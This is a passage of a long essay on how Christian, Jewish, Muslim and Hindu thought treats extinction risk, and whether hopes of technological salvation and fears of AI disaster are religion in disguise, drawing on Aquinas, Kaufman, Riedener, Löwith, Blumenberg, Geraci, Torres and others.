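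Belief in providence gives a broader reason for trust. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas taught that God knows everything, can do anything that involves no contradiction, and loves everything that exists. No disaster could surprise or defeat such a God. He has allowed terrible ones, so his care can't mean preventing them all, but believers trust that he has reasons for what he allows and can bring good out of it.

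Christians also expect God to raise the dead and renew the world. Paul compares the present body to a seed and the risen body to the plant that grows from it, and Revelation ends with a city where people no longer die. For a Christian with this hope, even a war that killed everyone would not be the end of humanity.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Aleteia, a Catholic website, published an article for readers frightened by such warnings. The writer compares these warnings with earlier fears, such as the Y2K bug, and urges readers to trust that God controls history. But the writer accepts that AI may turn against humans and doesn't promise that God will prevent the disaster. The writer wants people to do everything they can to prevent a third world war and to stop companies from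 building an AI that could target humans.

The Y2K bug is a poor example of a needless fear, since programmers spent years correcting software before 2000. The writer's claim that "it really doesn't matter when the world will end", because salvation matters most, also fits badly with the call for prevention. The claim is doubtful even on Christian grounds. According to the Second Letter of Peter, God delays the end so that more people have time to repent, so an early end would deny some people that chance.

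*One Cheer for Carl Sagan*, an editorial in the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today*, combines the two ideas more carefully. It rejects fatalism and says Christians must work for peace as hard as Sagan did, but denies that survival on Earth is the highest value. A Christian who agrees will try hard to prevent a nuclear war, but might refuse to do certain things even to survive one.

### Trust and effort

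In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) compares extinction with road accidents. He argues that if every accident accords with God's will, this might comfort Christians, but they should still stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. They don't know God's reasons, so they can't use them to predict which cars will crash.

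Aquinas reconciled God's control with human effort by arguing that God usually works through ordinary causes, including human choices. A farmer can thank God for a crop he sowed himself. Similarly, God could prevent a nuclear war through a treaty, and a believer would have no grounds for thinking that God would have prevented it without the treaty.

The philosopher Dominic Roser has suggested that Christianity allows people to give up some control. Riedener finds this unstable, because he thinks that God's existence must either leave the need for caution unchanged or remove it completely. But God's existence could also reduce the need for caution without removing it. If a driver believed that God prevents half of all crashes, she could expect checking her brakes to do half as much good. However, she has no way of knowing whether God prevents half of all crashes, nearly all or none.

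Jewish teachers warned against relying on miracles in everyday life. Deuteronomy tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. The Talmud advises people never to stand in a dangerous place and expect a miracle, because the miracle may not happen, and if it does, it will reduce their merit. Saving a life also takes priority over the Sabbath, even when the danger is uncertain. This rule is directly relevant to existential risk, where people often have to act before they know how great the danger is.

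In one story, the second caliph, Umar, turned back from a journey to Syria in the seventh century after hearing that plague had broken out there. One of his commanders asked whether he was running away from what God had decreed. Umar answered that he was going from one decree of God to another. If a man's camels could graze on either the green or the barren side of a valley, he explained, God would have decreed whichever side the man chose. Umar thought God's decree covered his choice to avoid the plague, so it gave him no reason to go on.

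A popular saying attributed to Muhammad, though some scholars have questioned its reliability, likewise tells a man to tie up his camel and then trust in God. The theologian al-Ghazali thought a hungry man was mad if he trusted God to feed him and would not reach for the food in front of him. But he distinguished means that are certain to work from those that will probably work and those that are fanciful. Eating is certain to relieve hunger, while carrying food on a journey will probably prevent it, and he allowed people of exceptional faith to travel without food. Most protections against extinction will at best probably work, so a Muslim could argue about how far trust in God may replace them. But it would be hard to defend someone who risked other people's lives by going without such protections.

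Both religions also have a saying about planting a tree as the world ends. In the Jewish version, the first-century rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai says that anyone holding a sapling when the Messiah arrives should plant it before going out to greet him. In the Islamic version, Muhammad says that a man holding a palm shoot when the last hour comes should plant it if he can. At least in the Islamic version, the tree will be of little use to anyone, so planting it must be worth doing for some reason besides its results.

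### Kaufman's challenge

Christian theologians were slow to consider what nuclear weapons might mean for these beliefs. In 1949 the influential American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was fairly sure that atomic weapons wouldn't endanger the world as a whole. In *Theology after Hiroshima*, Bauckham (1985) found very little strictly theological discussion even in two important books on the churches and the bomb.

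Gordon Kaufman, a theologian at Harvard, thought that nuclear weapons required Christians to rethink their idea of God. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), he argued that Christians had traditionally expected God to end history and could look forward to that end as his victory over evil. He thought a nuclear war would instead end history through human folly, achieving nothing and leaving no one to learn from it or comfort the victims.

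James (2025), in *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On*, explains why Kaufman thought belief in God's control had become dangerous. In Kaufman's view, people who are sure God will preserve humanity can't fully face the possibility of extinction, so they don't take full responsibility for preventing it. He therefore wanted Christians to stop believing that God controls history. He also rejected hope for life after death, because he thought it would make the danger seem less urgent.

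Kaufman continued to use the word "God". He thought it reminded people that their power and their values are limited, and he later used it to mean the creativity through which new things keep appearing in the universe. That creativity would outlast humanity but would not protect it. So in practice, Kaufman agreed with Sagan that people can't count on outside help.

A believer could object that a belief may be true even if it makes people careless. But Kaufman thought that God's nature is beyond human knowledge and that people have to construct their ideas of God, so they should judge those ideas partly by how they lead people to live. His argument has much less force for Christians who think that God has revealed what he is like. They would have to find a way to live responsibly with that knowledge, rather than choose a safer idea of God.

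James, a Presbyterian pastor, also thinks Kaufman was wrong to treat God's power and human responsibility as rivals. He cites the theologian Kathryn Tanner, who holds that God's action strengthens people's ability to act. James adds that people deal with danger better when they are calm and confident that good will finally triumph than when they feel they are in a constant emergency. Snyder Belousek, in *God, Evil and Nonviolence*, similarly argues that traditional beliefs about creation and the end of the world give people a more stable reason to remain nonviolent than Kaufman's theology does. Surveys would be needed to establish how believers actually behave, since neither argument does so.

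### Whether God would allow extinction

In *Will History End in Nuclear War?*, Wigg-Stevenson (2022) compares the traditional Christian view of history to a children's bowling party. Guardrails keep the ball out of the gutter, so it reaches the pins however badly the children throw it. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be like a ball that broke through the guardrail. Christians have usually thought that God has already built such guardrails, whereas Yudkowsky hoped that people might one day build them.

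Wigg-Stevenson describes three ways Christians could respond. They could follow Hal Lindsey, an American premillennialist whose bestsellers matched biblical prophecies to current events, and think such a war may be how God plans to end the world. They could agree with the evangelist Billy Graham that God won't let it happen, or with Kaufman that everything depends on people. Wigg-Stevenson rejects each answer taken alone. He thinks the first excuses evil because God will bring good out of it, the second puts God to the test, and the third gives up Christian hope.

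His own solution is to accept all three claims: God won't allow extinction, people must do everything they can to prevent it, and if it happened anyway it would be both God's judgement and their fault. This is consistent if he means that people have the power to destroy humanity but God will make sure they never do. It is less helpful for judging how great the danger is, because he also writes that such a war "definitely could" happen. He would presumably answer that people shouldn't base their efforts on a forecast of what God will do.

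*Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, by a Catholic priest, takes the possibility of failure more seriously. It argues that Christians have wrongly assumed that humanity will last until a moment God has already chosen. Some early Christians thought that people could affect the date of the end. Tertullian prayed for it to be delayed, and Justin Martyr believed that God was holding back the world's destruction for the sake of Christians. If the date depends partly on what people do, the paper argues, humanity may also be able to fail completely, just as a person can waste the life God wanted for her.

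The priest posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible. A former Catholic objected that the argument contradicts the creeds, which say that Christ will judge "the living and the dead", and added that Paul expects some people to be alive when Christ returns. The priest answered that theologians have long had to reconcile providence with the failure of individuals, and that he was optimistic about reconciling it with the failure of the species. The critic accepted that individuals can fail, but said that Christians believe this because scripture teaches it. Scripture doesn't teach that humanity might die out before Christ returns, the critic argued, and seems to rule it out.

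The priest could have appealed to the Book of Jeremiah, in which God says he will reconsider the good he has promised a nation if it does evil. This shows that some of God's promises have conditions, but the passage is about nations, not the return of Christ. The critic has the better case on the text of the Bible.

Riedener agrees with the priest that extinction is possible. If God has allowed all the misery in history, he argues, he might allow this too. He cites a passage in Revelation in which the nations gather for war shortly before the earth and the heavens disappear. But in that passage God destroys the armies with fire from heaven. A passage in Matthew's Gospel supports Billy Graham. In it, Jesus foretells suffering so severe that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short.

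This promise, if it is one, rules out less than it may seem to, because Christ could find living people to judge even if only a few thousand had survived. In Parfit's comparison, a Christian could therefore rule out the war that kills everyone but not the war that kills 99%, and she would have every reason to work against the second. She also couldn't rule out a lasting world tyranny. The promise would make a large practical difference only for people who, like Parfit, think that losing the last 1% matters more than losing the first 99%.

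In the Qur'an, a trumpet blast kills everyone in the heavens and on earth except those whom God wishes to spare, and a second blast raises the dead. Only God knows when this will happen, so Muslims are free to treat any particular war or disease as something they should try to prevent.

### Ends that are not final

Many Hindu texts describe time as a cycle in which every end of the world is followed by a new beginning. In the *Vishnu Purana*, a day in the life of the creator god Brahma lasts 4.32 billion years. The world then dissolves, and it begins again after an equally long night. By a traditional reckoning, the present age of decline began in 3102 BC and will last 432,000 years, of which about 427,000 remain.

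Many Hindus don't take these figures literally. Someone who did would have less reason to worry about extinction, because it would be a very long time away and wouldn't be permanent. This view would resemble that of Xenophanes, who believed in recurring floods.

But a person can accept this view of time and still think she has urgent duties. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that he has a right to his actions but not to their results. Krishna also tells him to act to hold the world together, and says that the worlds would perish if Krishna himself stopped acting. The formula for what effort is worth can't describe such a duty, because it values effort only by the loss it prevents. Arjuna should do his part even if the outcome is certain. This protects him from both complacency and despair, but a government choosing between spending on vaccines and on tracking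 asteroids still has to compare results.

### A duty not to destroy humanity

Riedener also thinks that Christians have a duty to prevent extinction, but he doesn't base it on the number of people who might live. By his figures, a utilitarian would value raising the chance of another billion good years by a millionth of a percentage point as much as a billion lives. Riedener doubts that Christian love supports this reasoning, because he thinks it is more about making existing people happy than about bringing more happy people into existence.

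He relies on Aquinas instead, and focuses on cases where humans wipe themselves out and leave no intelligent successor. Aquinas thought that people can learn what God wants by looking at the inclinations he gave them, which include having and raising children. This duty falls on humanity as a whole rather than on each individual. If humanity destroyed itself, it would permanently fail in this duty and in every other purpose it has on Earth.

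Riedener adds that such an end would show pride, which Aquinas considered the worst of sins. People would have built weapons or machines they couldn't control, and would have made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. They would also have destroyed humanity, which Aquinas considered the most valuable part of the physical world because only humans can know God and so bear his image.

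Christians don't have to accept all of these arguments. Riedener mentions that Paul seems to have wished everyone were celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought having children was evil. The argument about pride applies well to a nuclear war but less well to an asteroid, though he thinks it would be presumptuous to assume that no asteroid could destroy humanity. The same argument could also count against some of the technology that Kurzweil hopes will save people, since a plan to abolish death and fill the universe with human intelligence might be proud too. The argument about God's image is the hardest for Christians to reject. It gives them a reason to regret even a painless, voluntary extinction, which is acceptable on an equivalence view.

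He treats preventing self-inflicted extinction as a duty not to do harm, which makes it stricter than a duty to do good. People can't make up for neglecting it by giving generously to the poor, just as a donation to a hospital doesn't entitle anyone to drive dangerously. The duty is no weaker if the victims would live a thousand years from now. Aquinas also held that some acts are wrong whatever their results, which limits what people may do to prevent extinction. A utilitarian might have to kill an innocent scientist if this reduced the risk enough, but a Thomist, a follower of Aquinas, would not be allowed to.

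This argument works better for people who create a danger than for those who might protect others from it. A company that builds a risky AI is like the dangerous driver, while someone who has never worked on AI has harmed nobody, and any help she gives looks more like charity. Riedener avoids the problem by asking what humanity as a whole should do, but that leaves open how much each person is obliged to do.

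The duty also can't be absolute, because almost every powerful technology carries some risk. Aquinas allowed people to risk a bad side effect if the good they intended was large enough and they took due care. A Thomist therefore has to weigh harms against benefits, though she would start from the view that wiping out humanity is a grave wrong as well as a great loss. She would probably reject Bostrom's gamble on superintelligence, particularly if a delay would make it safer and lose little of the benefit.

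### When hope in technology becomes idolatry

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters fears that hope in technology can become idolatry, meaning that people give the trust or worship that belongs to God to something they have made. *Technological Salvation?* (Peters, 2025) draws partly on the physicist Adam Becker's secular criticism of Silicon Valley's "dream of technology as salvation from all threats". Becker argues that war, inequality and global warming are mainly political problems, so more intelligent machines won't solve them. Peters adds the religious explanation that greed and pride caused these problems, and that people will bring the same faults to whatever they build next.

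Becker overstates his case when he writes that no human problem that might lead to war or ecological disaster has a technological fix. Cheap solar power lets people emit less carbon even if they remain just as selfish. The cleaner indoor air that Ord recommends would prevent infections without making anyone more virtuous. Becker and Peters are more convincing when they say that technology alone isn't enough. Someone has to decide who gets it and stop others from using it as a weapon.

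Catholic teaching makes a similar distinction. Peters quotes *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on AI that the Vatican issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis. It encourages science and technology as part of how people work with God to perfect the world, but calls it idolatry to put "an artifact of human making" in God's place. Francis's successor chose the name Leo XIV mainly because Leo XIII had written an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, about workers in the industrial revolution. The new pope thought AI posed similar challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

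Leo XIV signed his own encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after his predecessor's. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. His choice of date suggests he sees AI as a social question about how people live and work, as well as a technical one.

The Bible often uses cities to show the difference between work and idolatry. In Genesis, the people of Babel build a city with a tower that reaches the heavens, to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In Revelation, the new Jerusalem comes down from heaven as a gift, and kings then bring the splendour of the nations into it. On this view, what people make can have a place in the world God renews, but they can't build that world by themselves. Peters cites Nathan Mladin of Theos, a British religious think tank, who draws the same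 contrast about the body. Mladin says transhumanists treat the body as a project to complete, while Christians expect to receive an imperishable one from God.

A transhumanist can reply that relieving suffering isn't idolatry. Jesus healed the sick, and Christians have founded hospitals for centuries. Few Christians think a patient who takes antibiotics has stopped trusting God. If curing one disease of old age is an act of love, it is hard to see why curing ten would be a sin, even if patients then lived to 150.

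This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ageing is a limit people ought to accept. But Peters objects mainly to expecting technology to protect humanity from everything, and a doctor can treat a patient without expecting that. His criticism therefore applies better to Kurzweil than to Huxley, who promised much less. An atheist has no God to betray, so the charge against her can mean only that she trusts technology more than the evidence justifies. Bernal also warned against this mistake.

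### Believers who expect rescue through technology

Some believers think God means to save people through technology. Fedorov, with his common task of raising the dead, is the clearest early example. He thought the prophecies of a terrible end were only warnings. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but its people repent and God spares it. Fedorov believed that humanity could escape the Last Judgement in the same way if it united to raise the dead.

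American members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Its members believe that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for achieving immortality, resurrection and the renewal of the world. They also accept a duty to prepare for the risks of future technology. Their ideas build on the Latter-day Saint teaching that humans can become like God, which most other Christians reject. Some Christians in other churches are also transhumanists.

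These believers can't simply wait for God, because they think he acts through the work they would neglect by waiting. They also have more reason than most Christians to fear extinction, because it might leave nobody to raise the dead.

Mladin's contrast is a serious objection to religious transhumanism. If eternal life is a gift, people can't manufacture it, and anyone who tries may have misunderstood what God offers. Religious transhumanists can answer that Christians already pray for their daily bread and also work to make it. The comparison works for a longer life, which would still be an ordinary human life with its faults. It works less well for resurrection, because Christians hope to rise free from sin as well as death, and no one knows how a laboratory could provide that.

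## Is technological salvation a religion under another name?

The Mormon Transhumanist Association is open about the religious nature of its hope, but most people who expect technology to save them are not. Ray Kurzweil can joke about the likeness to religion, and *The Singularity Is Near* includes a picture of him holding a sign with the book's title, like a street prophet. But the sociologist James Hughes, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), reports that most people who share Kurzweil's expectations angrily reject any such likeness and say they are only extrapolating from scientific evidence.

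Someone who calls the hope for technological salvation a religion may mean that its ideas came from religion, that they have the same structure as religious ideas, or that they are false or unreliable as a result. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Proving that an idea came from religion and still resembles it does not show that the idea is less likely to be true. Ted Peters and the Vatican make a separate charge of idolatry, which assumes that there is a God who deserves the trust people place in technology.

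### Where the hope came from

In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology without God. Aristotle had expected the arts to flourish and perish repeatedly. Jews and Christians instead taught that history moves towards a goal, and on Löwith's account modern people kept the goal after they stopped believing in the God who had set it. Moynihan explains in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that this was a serious charge because modern thinkers claimed to rely on reason alone. If Löwith was right, they had taken their central belief from the tradition they rejected, and had no right to it.

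Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse did not come. As the centuries passed, they saw their discoveries and inventions accumulate and began to feel that they were making history themselves. As Christians, they had learned to ask where the whole of history was going, and they kept asking after they gave up the Christian answer. So they stretched progress, a sensible idea about knowledge and tools, until it seemed to supply the purpose of history. Blumenberg blamed Christianity for this exaggeration because it had promised too much. He called the process "reoccupation", because a new idea fills a position that an old one has left empty.

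Blumenberg also thought that eschatology and the idea of progress differ in kind. Eschatology describes an event that breaks into history from outside, whereas a believer in progress expects more of what people can already observe.

If Löwith is right, the hope for technological salvation has no basis once people no longer believe in God. If Blumenberg is right, it may contain a reasonable expectation about medicine and machines that people have exaggerated, and they can keep the reasonable part.

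Some cases clearly fit Löwith's account. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, came to believe that evolution was moving towards a planetary mind, and eventually towards an "Omega Point" of union with God. He accepted that this would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". According to Hughes, the futurist John Smart often points out how much his own forecast of a "global brain" resembles Teilhard's, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has borrowed the name Omega for the singularity. The people concerned have been open about this ancestry, and about Fedorov's.

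The hope of curing more diseases fits Blumenberg's account better. People who saw vaccination end smallpox had a reason to expect further cures, whatever they thought about the Last Judgement. Kurzweil's singularity falls between the two. He arrives at 2045 by extending trends he has measured, as a believer in progress would. But the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who introduced the idea in a 1993 paper, took the word from the centre of a black hole, where physicists cannot predict what will happen. An event after which the past is no guide to the future sounds much more like eschatology.

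The historian David Noble traced the ancestry much further back in *The Religion of Technology*. Hughes summarises him as arguing that medieval theologies in favour of technology lead continuously to the space programme, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering, and calls the argument "somewhat overwrought". At least part of it is well supported. At the end of his *New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon wrote that humanity lost both its innocence and its power over nature when Adam fell, and that religion could partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. But Bacon also wanted to relieve sickness and poverty, and people can share that aim without believing the story of Adam. Evidence that religion helped motivate a project therefore doesn't show that the project depends on religion.

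Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared countries to find out whether religion still shapes these hopes. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes how popular science writers in the United States promise that people will leave their bodies and live forever in machines. In Japan, where followers of Shinto find sacred power in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers, people have more often welcomed robots into ordinary life. When the first industrial robots arrived there, Shinto priests often performed rites in the factories and workers brought flowers. Geraci concludes that a society's religious background affects what its people want from machines, even if they no longer think of themselves as religious.

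The comparison is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Hughes's chapter also complicates it. The followers of Nichiren, a thirteenth-century Japanese monk, believed that they lived in a degenerate age and that Japan would be the base for converting the whole world to Buddhism. Japan therefore had its own tradition of waiting for a transformed world. If Geraci is right about Japanese attitudes to robots, that tradition did not lead to a hope of escaping into machines, so such a tradition is not enough to produce that hope.

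### How close the resemblance is

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give them purified bodies so that they could live in it. Geraci finds all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. These writers feel alienated by the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and loses everything it has learned when it dies. Their new world is a virtual one inside computers. Instead of a purified body, each person would have a mind that runs as software and can be copied without limit.

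The likeness to religion extends to details. Moravec and Kurzweil think that future minds could simulate dead people so accurately that those people would in effect live again, and that intelligence will spread until the universe becomes one enormous thinking computer. They trust evolution, which they think leads inevitably to machines more intelligent than people, much as ancient writers trusted God's plan to bring about the new world.

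Geraci admits that not everyone he discusses agrees. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. More importantly, the pattern must end in a new world. An excerpt from the book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* in ThePrint calls Hollywood disaster films "eschatological", not "apocalyptic", because they show the end of one age but not the start of a better one. The same is true of the belief that AI will kill everyone and that nothing will follow, which is Anders's naked apocalypse with AI in place of nuclear weapons. Geraci's pattern therefore describes Kurzweil's hope much better than it describes the fear of extinction.

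Hughes uses a broader category, millennialism, which he defines as the expectation that a perfect world will follow the destruction of the present one. He finds it all over the world. In one Buddhist scripture, people recoil from a terrible war and build a civilisation where they live for thousands of years, marry at about 500 and get whatever they need from wishing trees in the public squares. This is much like what Kurzweil describes, but nobody thinks he got his ideas from the scripture. People everywhere dislike war, hunger and death, so they may well imagine similar futures without copying one another, which makes even a close resemblance weak evidence that one idea came from another.

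Hughes, who has led a transhumanist organisation, thinks millennial habits of mind bias people's judgement of catastrophic risks in four ways. Utopians are too optimistic and apocalyptics too pessimistic. Fatalists assume that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, and messianists believe that one person, group or project has a unique part to play in it. He does not treat every such attitude as a mistake. He considers the terror people felt during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted", and accepts that humanity would be helpless against a nearby collision of neutron stars. The four biases are therefore useful things to check for, but nobody can tell whether a pessimist is biased without first working out how bad things really are.

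Religious believers also disagree about how much people can do to prevent catastrophe. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik points out that most apocalyptic traditions are fatalistic. Some American premillennialists regard working for peace in the Middle East as a denial of God's plan. But *Avertive Apocalypticism* (Wojcik, 2011) also describes believers who think they can stop the catastrophe they foresee. Veronica Lueken, a visionary in New York, shared messages she attributed to the Virgin Mary, warning that a comet and a world war would together kill three-quarters of humanity unless enough people prayed and repented.

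Wojcik puts some secular warnings in the same broad category, including Rachel Carson's book about pesticides and Jonathan Schell's about nuclear war. A call to action therefore doesn't show that a warning is secular. Religious and secular warnings usually differ in where their instructions come from. Lueken's followers believed they could avert the comet only by doing what Mary told them. Schell's readers could examine his reasons for fearing nuclear war, accept them, and still prefer a different remedy.

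The table compares two religious expectations with two secular ones.

| | Premillennialism | Lueken's prophecies | Kurzweil's singularity | Ord on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the end | God's plan for history | God's anger at sin | Accelerating technology | Mostly dangerous technology |
| Agent of rescue | Christ | God, if Mary's pleas succeed | Machines and the people who merge with them | People and their institutions |
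| Who is saved | The faithful | The world if enough people repent | Those with access to the technology, and perhaps the dead | Humanity as a whole, including later generations |
| Certainty | Complete | Depends on repentance | Close to complete | None; about a 1 in 6 risk this century |
| Human control | None over the outcome | Some, through obedience | Little over whether it happens | A great deal |
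| Openness to refutation | Dates can fail, but the belief has no deadline | Very little, since prayer can explain a quiet year | Dates and trends can fail | Particular dangers can be studied; the total can't be tested |

Kurzweil is closest to the premillennialists on certainty and control, but unlike most of them, he names a specific year, so his prediction can be checked.

### The critics' best case

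The most widely known criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose history of extinction appeared earlier in this report. *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, explains that the acronym they coined in 2023 stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap in membership and in their hopes for a vast technological future.

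Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the British and American eugenics movement, not to the Bible. They argue that the same prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Syed Mustafa Ali makes a related argument in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, that Geraci's account has gaps that show up when race is considered together with religion.

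Julian Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist, which supports part of this genealogy. The single label is less convincing, because it covers people who favor opposite policies. Some want superintelligence as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it in the near future. The practical advice is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the history. It is easier to check whether a program reads X-rays correctly than whether a system that is supposed to do everything is safe.

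Torres draws the comparison with religion more directly in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. Torres thinks people in Silicon Valley hold a descriptive eschatology, in which digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones within decades, and that many of them add the normative claim that this would be good. Elon Musk has written that humanity increasingly appears to be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has called succession to AI inevitable and said people should embrace it.

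Christians expect God to rescue human beings, but in the future Sutton describes, humans may disappear, much as most people in Bernal's future end up in a zoo or worse. Anyone offered technological salvation therefore has reason to ask who, or what, will be saved. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends this question to money and power, and argues that only a small elite could afford uploaded minds and homes on other planets. Hughes quotes Moravec as writing that any being that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten".

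Torres has less evidence about how many people think this way. The claim that "just about everyone in the Valley" expects a digital future rests on statements by a few prominent men and on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's account of opinions he hears, including some at a recent lunch. Torres also cites Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could give them. But the conjecture applies only if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, so someone can accept it and still think that people could stop that development. The heads of AI companies who called for a slower pace in September 2026 almost certainly believed that people have some control over it.

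Adam Becker, who wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025), made the objection that Peters borrowed: technology can't fix problems that are mainly political. Of all the criticisms, this one depends least on religion. If Becker is right, people who expect technology to save them have misunderstood what causes their problems, and they would be just as wrong if the Book of Revelation had never been written. The comparison with religion could help explain why they believe it anyway, but that explanation is useful only once someone has shown on other grounds that the belief is mistaken.

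### Whether the resemblance makes it false

Thelot finds six stages of religious eschatology in forecasts about superintelligence: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention that saves it, and a utopia. Thelot infers directly from these parallels that policymakers should worry less about warnings of an AI disaster, because such warnings mostly reveal old and buried fears.

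The stages fit too many stories. Thelot allows the intervention to be secular, and gives the example of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. By that standard, almost any story in which people notice a great danger and overcome it will fit most of the pattern. The history of the ozone layer does, with chemists as the prophets, followed by growing damage, a treaty and recovery, and the chemists were right. Nuclear war resembles Armageddon closely enough that Hal Lindsey saw it as a possible part of God's plan, but the missiles are real regardless of the resemblance. Torres's own warning also fits. Torres calls the ideology of Silicon Valley a threat as serious as thermonuclear war, and wants people to oppose it as urgently as they would a killer asteroid. If fitting the pattern were enough to discredit a warning, it would discredit this one too.

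An idea's origins are no better a guide to its truth than its shape is. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". Some of his colleagues disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later detected faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists now accept that the universe was once extremely hot and dense. It would have been a mistake to reject the theory because a priest proposed it.

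Moynihan defends worries about AI without denying that they have religious precursors. He finds medieval versions of both sides of the present argument. People who want superintelligence whatever the consequences remind him of the Brethren of the Free Spirit, who thought they could become divine by abandoning moral restraint. Those who fear it remind him of theologians such as William of Ockham, who distinguished what God has chosen to do from everything an all-powerful being could do, and were disturbed by the second. Researchers now make a similar distinction between an AI that shares human interests and one that may do anything.

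That last resemblance has a simple explanation that doesn't imply either side is irrational. Anyone who thinks hard about an agent far more powerful than humanity will want to know what stops it from doing terrible things. Medieval theologians asked this question first because they believed such an agent already existed.

Moynihan says these echoes do not rule out an extreme risk from AI. He draws a narrower lesson, close to Blumenberg's, that inherited expectations can distort how people think about a real danger, above all when they expect a safe AI to bring history to a perfect and final state. Someone who believes a perfect answer is within reach may want to impose it quickly and irreversibly. Moynihan wants people to make the world "survivable rather than solved", and he admits he stretched his own ideas too far in the closing pages of his book on extinction.

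This is a better use of the comparison than Thelot's, because it identifies a particular belief that people could drop while keeping the rest. A government can fund AI safety work without believing that AI will end all disagreement. Ord's long reflection largely avoids this criticism, since he wants people to argue about the future before they commit to one. But he assumes that enough reflection could show which future would be best, and Moynihan might doubt that the argument would ever end.

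The resemblance can still count as evidence against a warning, depending on how much more often false warnings have it than true ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that somebody gives a warning a 10% chance of being true and then notices that it has an apocalyptic shape. If 90% of false warnings and 80% of true ones have that shape, she should lower her estimate only to 9%. Suppose she notices instead that the prophet has named a date that happens to suit him. If 60% of false warnings do this but only 20% of true ones, her estimate should fall to less than 4%. A feature is therefore almost worthless as evidence if nearly every warning has it, but it can matter a good deal if it appears mainly in false ones.

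Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody publicly expected the world to end. The list is good evidence that people predict the end far too readily, so a new prediction is not by itself much cause for worry. It is much weaker evidence that humanity is safe, because if one of those predictions had come true and killed everyone, nobody would be left to consider the evidence.

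For the same reason, the record counts against some arguments more than others. People who expect the end in a particular year because they have found a code in the Book of Daniel are using a method that has failed many times, while an astronomer who expects a comet to hit the Earth is using one that has predicted eclipses for centuries. Forecasts about advanced AI fall in between. AI researchers promised far too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. This is a reason to distrust confident dates for paradise or disaster, but it is little evidence about the dangers of systems that people can now test.

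### Signs of religious-style reasoning

"Religious-style" is a slightly unfair name for bad forecasting. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that nobody knows the day or the hour, and the early Catholic Church discouraged attempts to calculate it. The caliph Umar did not expect God to protect him from the plague. Still, certain habits common among prophets make a forecast less trustworthy, even when the forecaster is an atheist.

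The clearest way to defend a failed prophecy is to treat the failure as a success. Elizabeth Clare Prophet, leader of the American group Church Universal and Triumphant, warned of a possible Soviet nuclear attack on or around 15 March 1990. Her followers built shelters in Montana, stocked them with hundreds of tons of food and went underground. When no attack came, she told them that their prayers and preparations had prevented it. Wojcik recounts that at least half of the three or four thousand people who had moved there left the area, some of them disillusioned, but those who stayed took the lack of an attack as proof of their faith.

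Programmers gave much the same explanation when computers kept working on 1 January 2000. Hughes thinks that a touch of millennial panic helped to secure funding for their repairs, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. People still dispute how much of this spending was necessary. But programmers could set a computer's clock forward, watch a program fail, repair it, and check that it now worked. Prophet could not test her prayers this way. Anyone who says that a warning prevented a disaster ought to be able to offer similar evidence.

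A second warning sign is confidence that no event could shake. Kurzweil's trust in trends that outlast every war and depression comes close to this, and Hughes notes that people who share his view also tend to dismiss bans, energy crises and incompetence as obstacles. Other historians of technology reply that some trends did stall, because engineers hit a problem they couldn't solve or because people didn't want the product. A forecast is an ordinary claim about the world if the forecaster can say what would slow the trend down; otherwise, trust in the trend has become a substitute for belief in providence.

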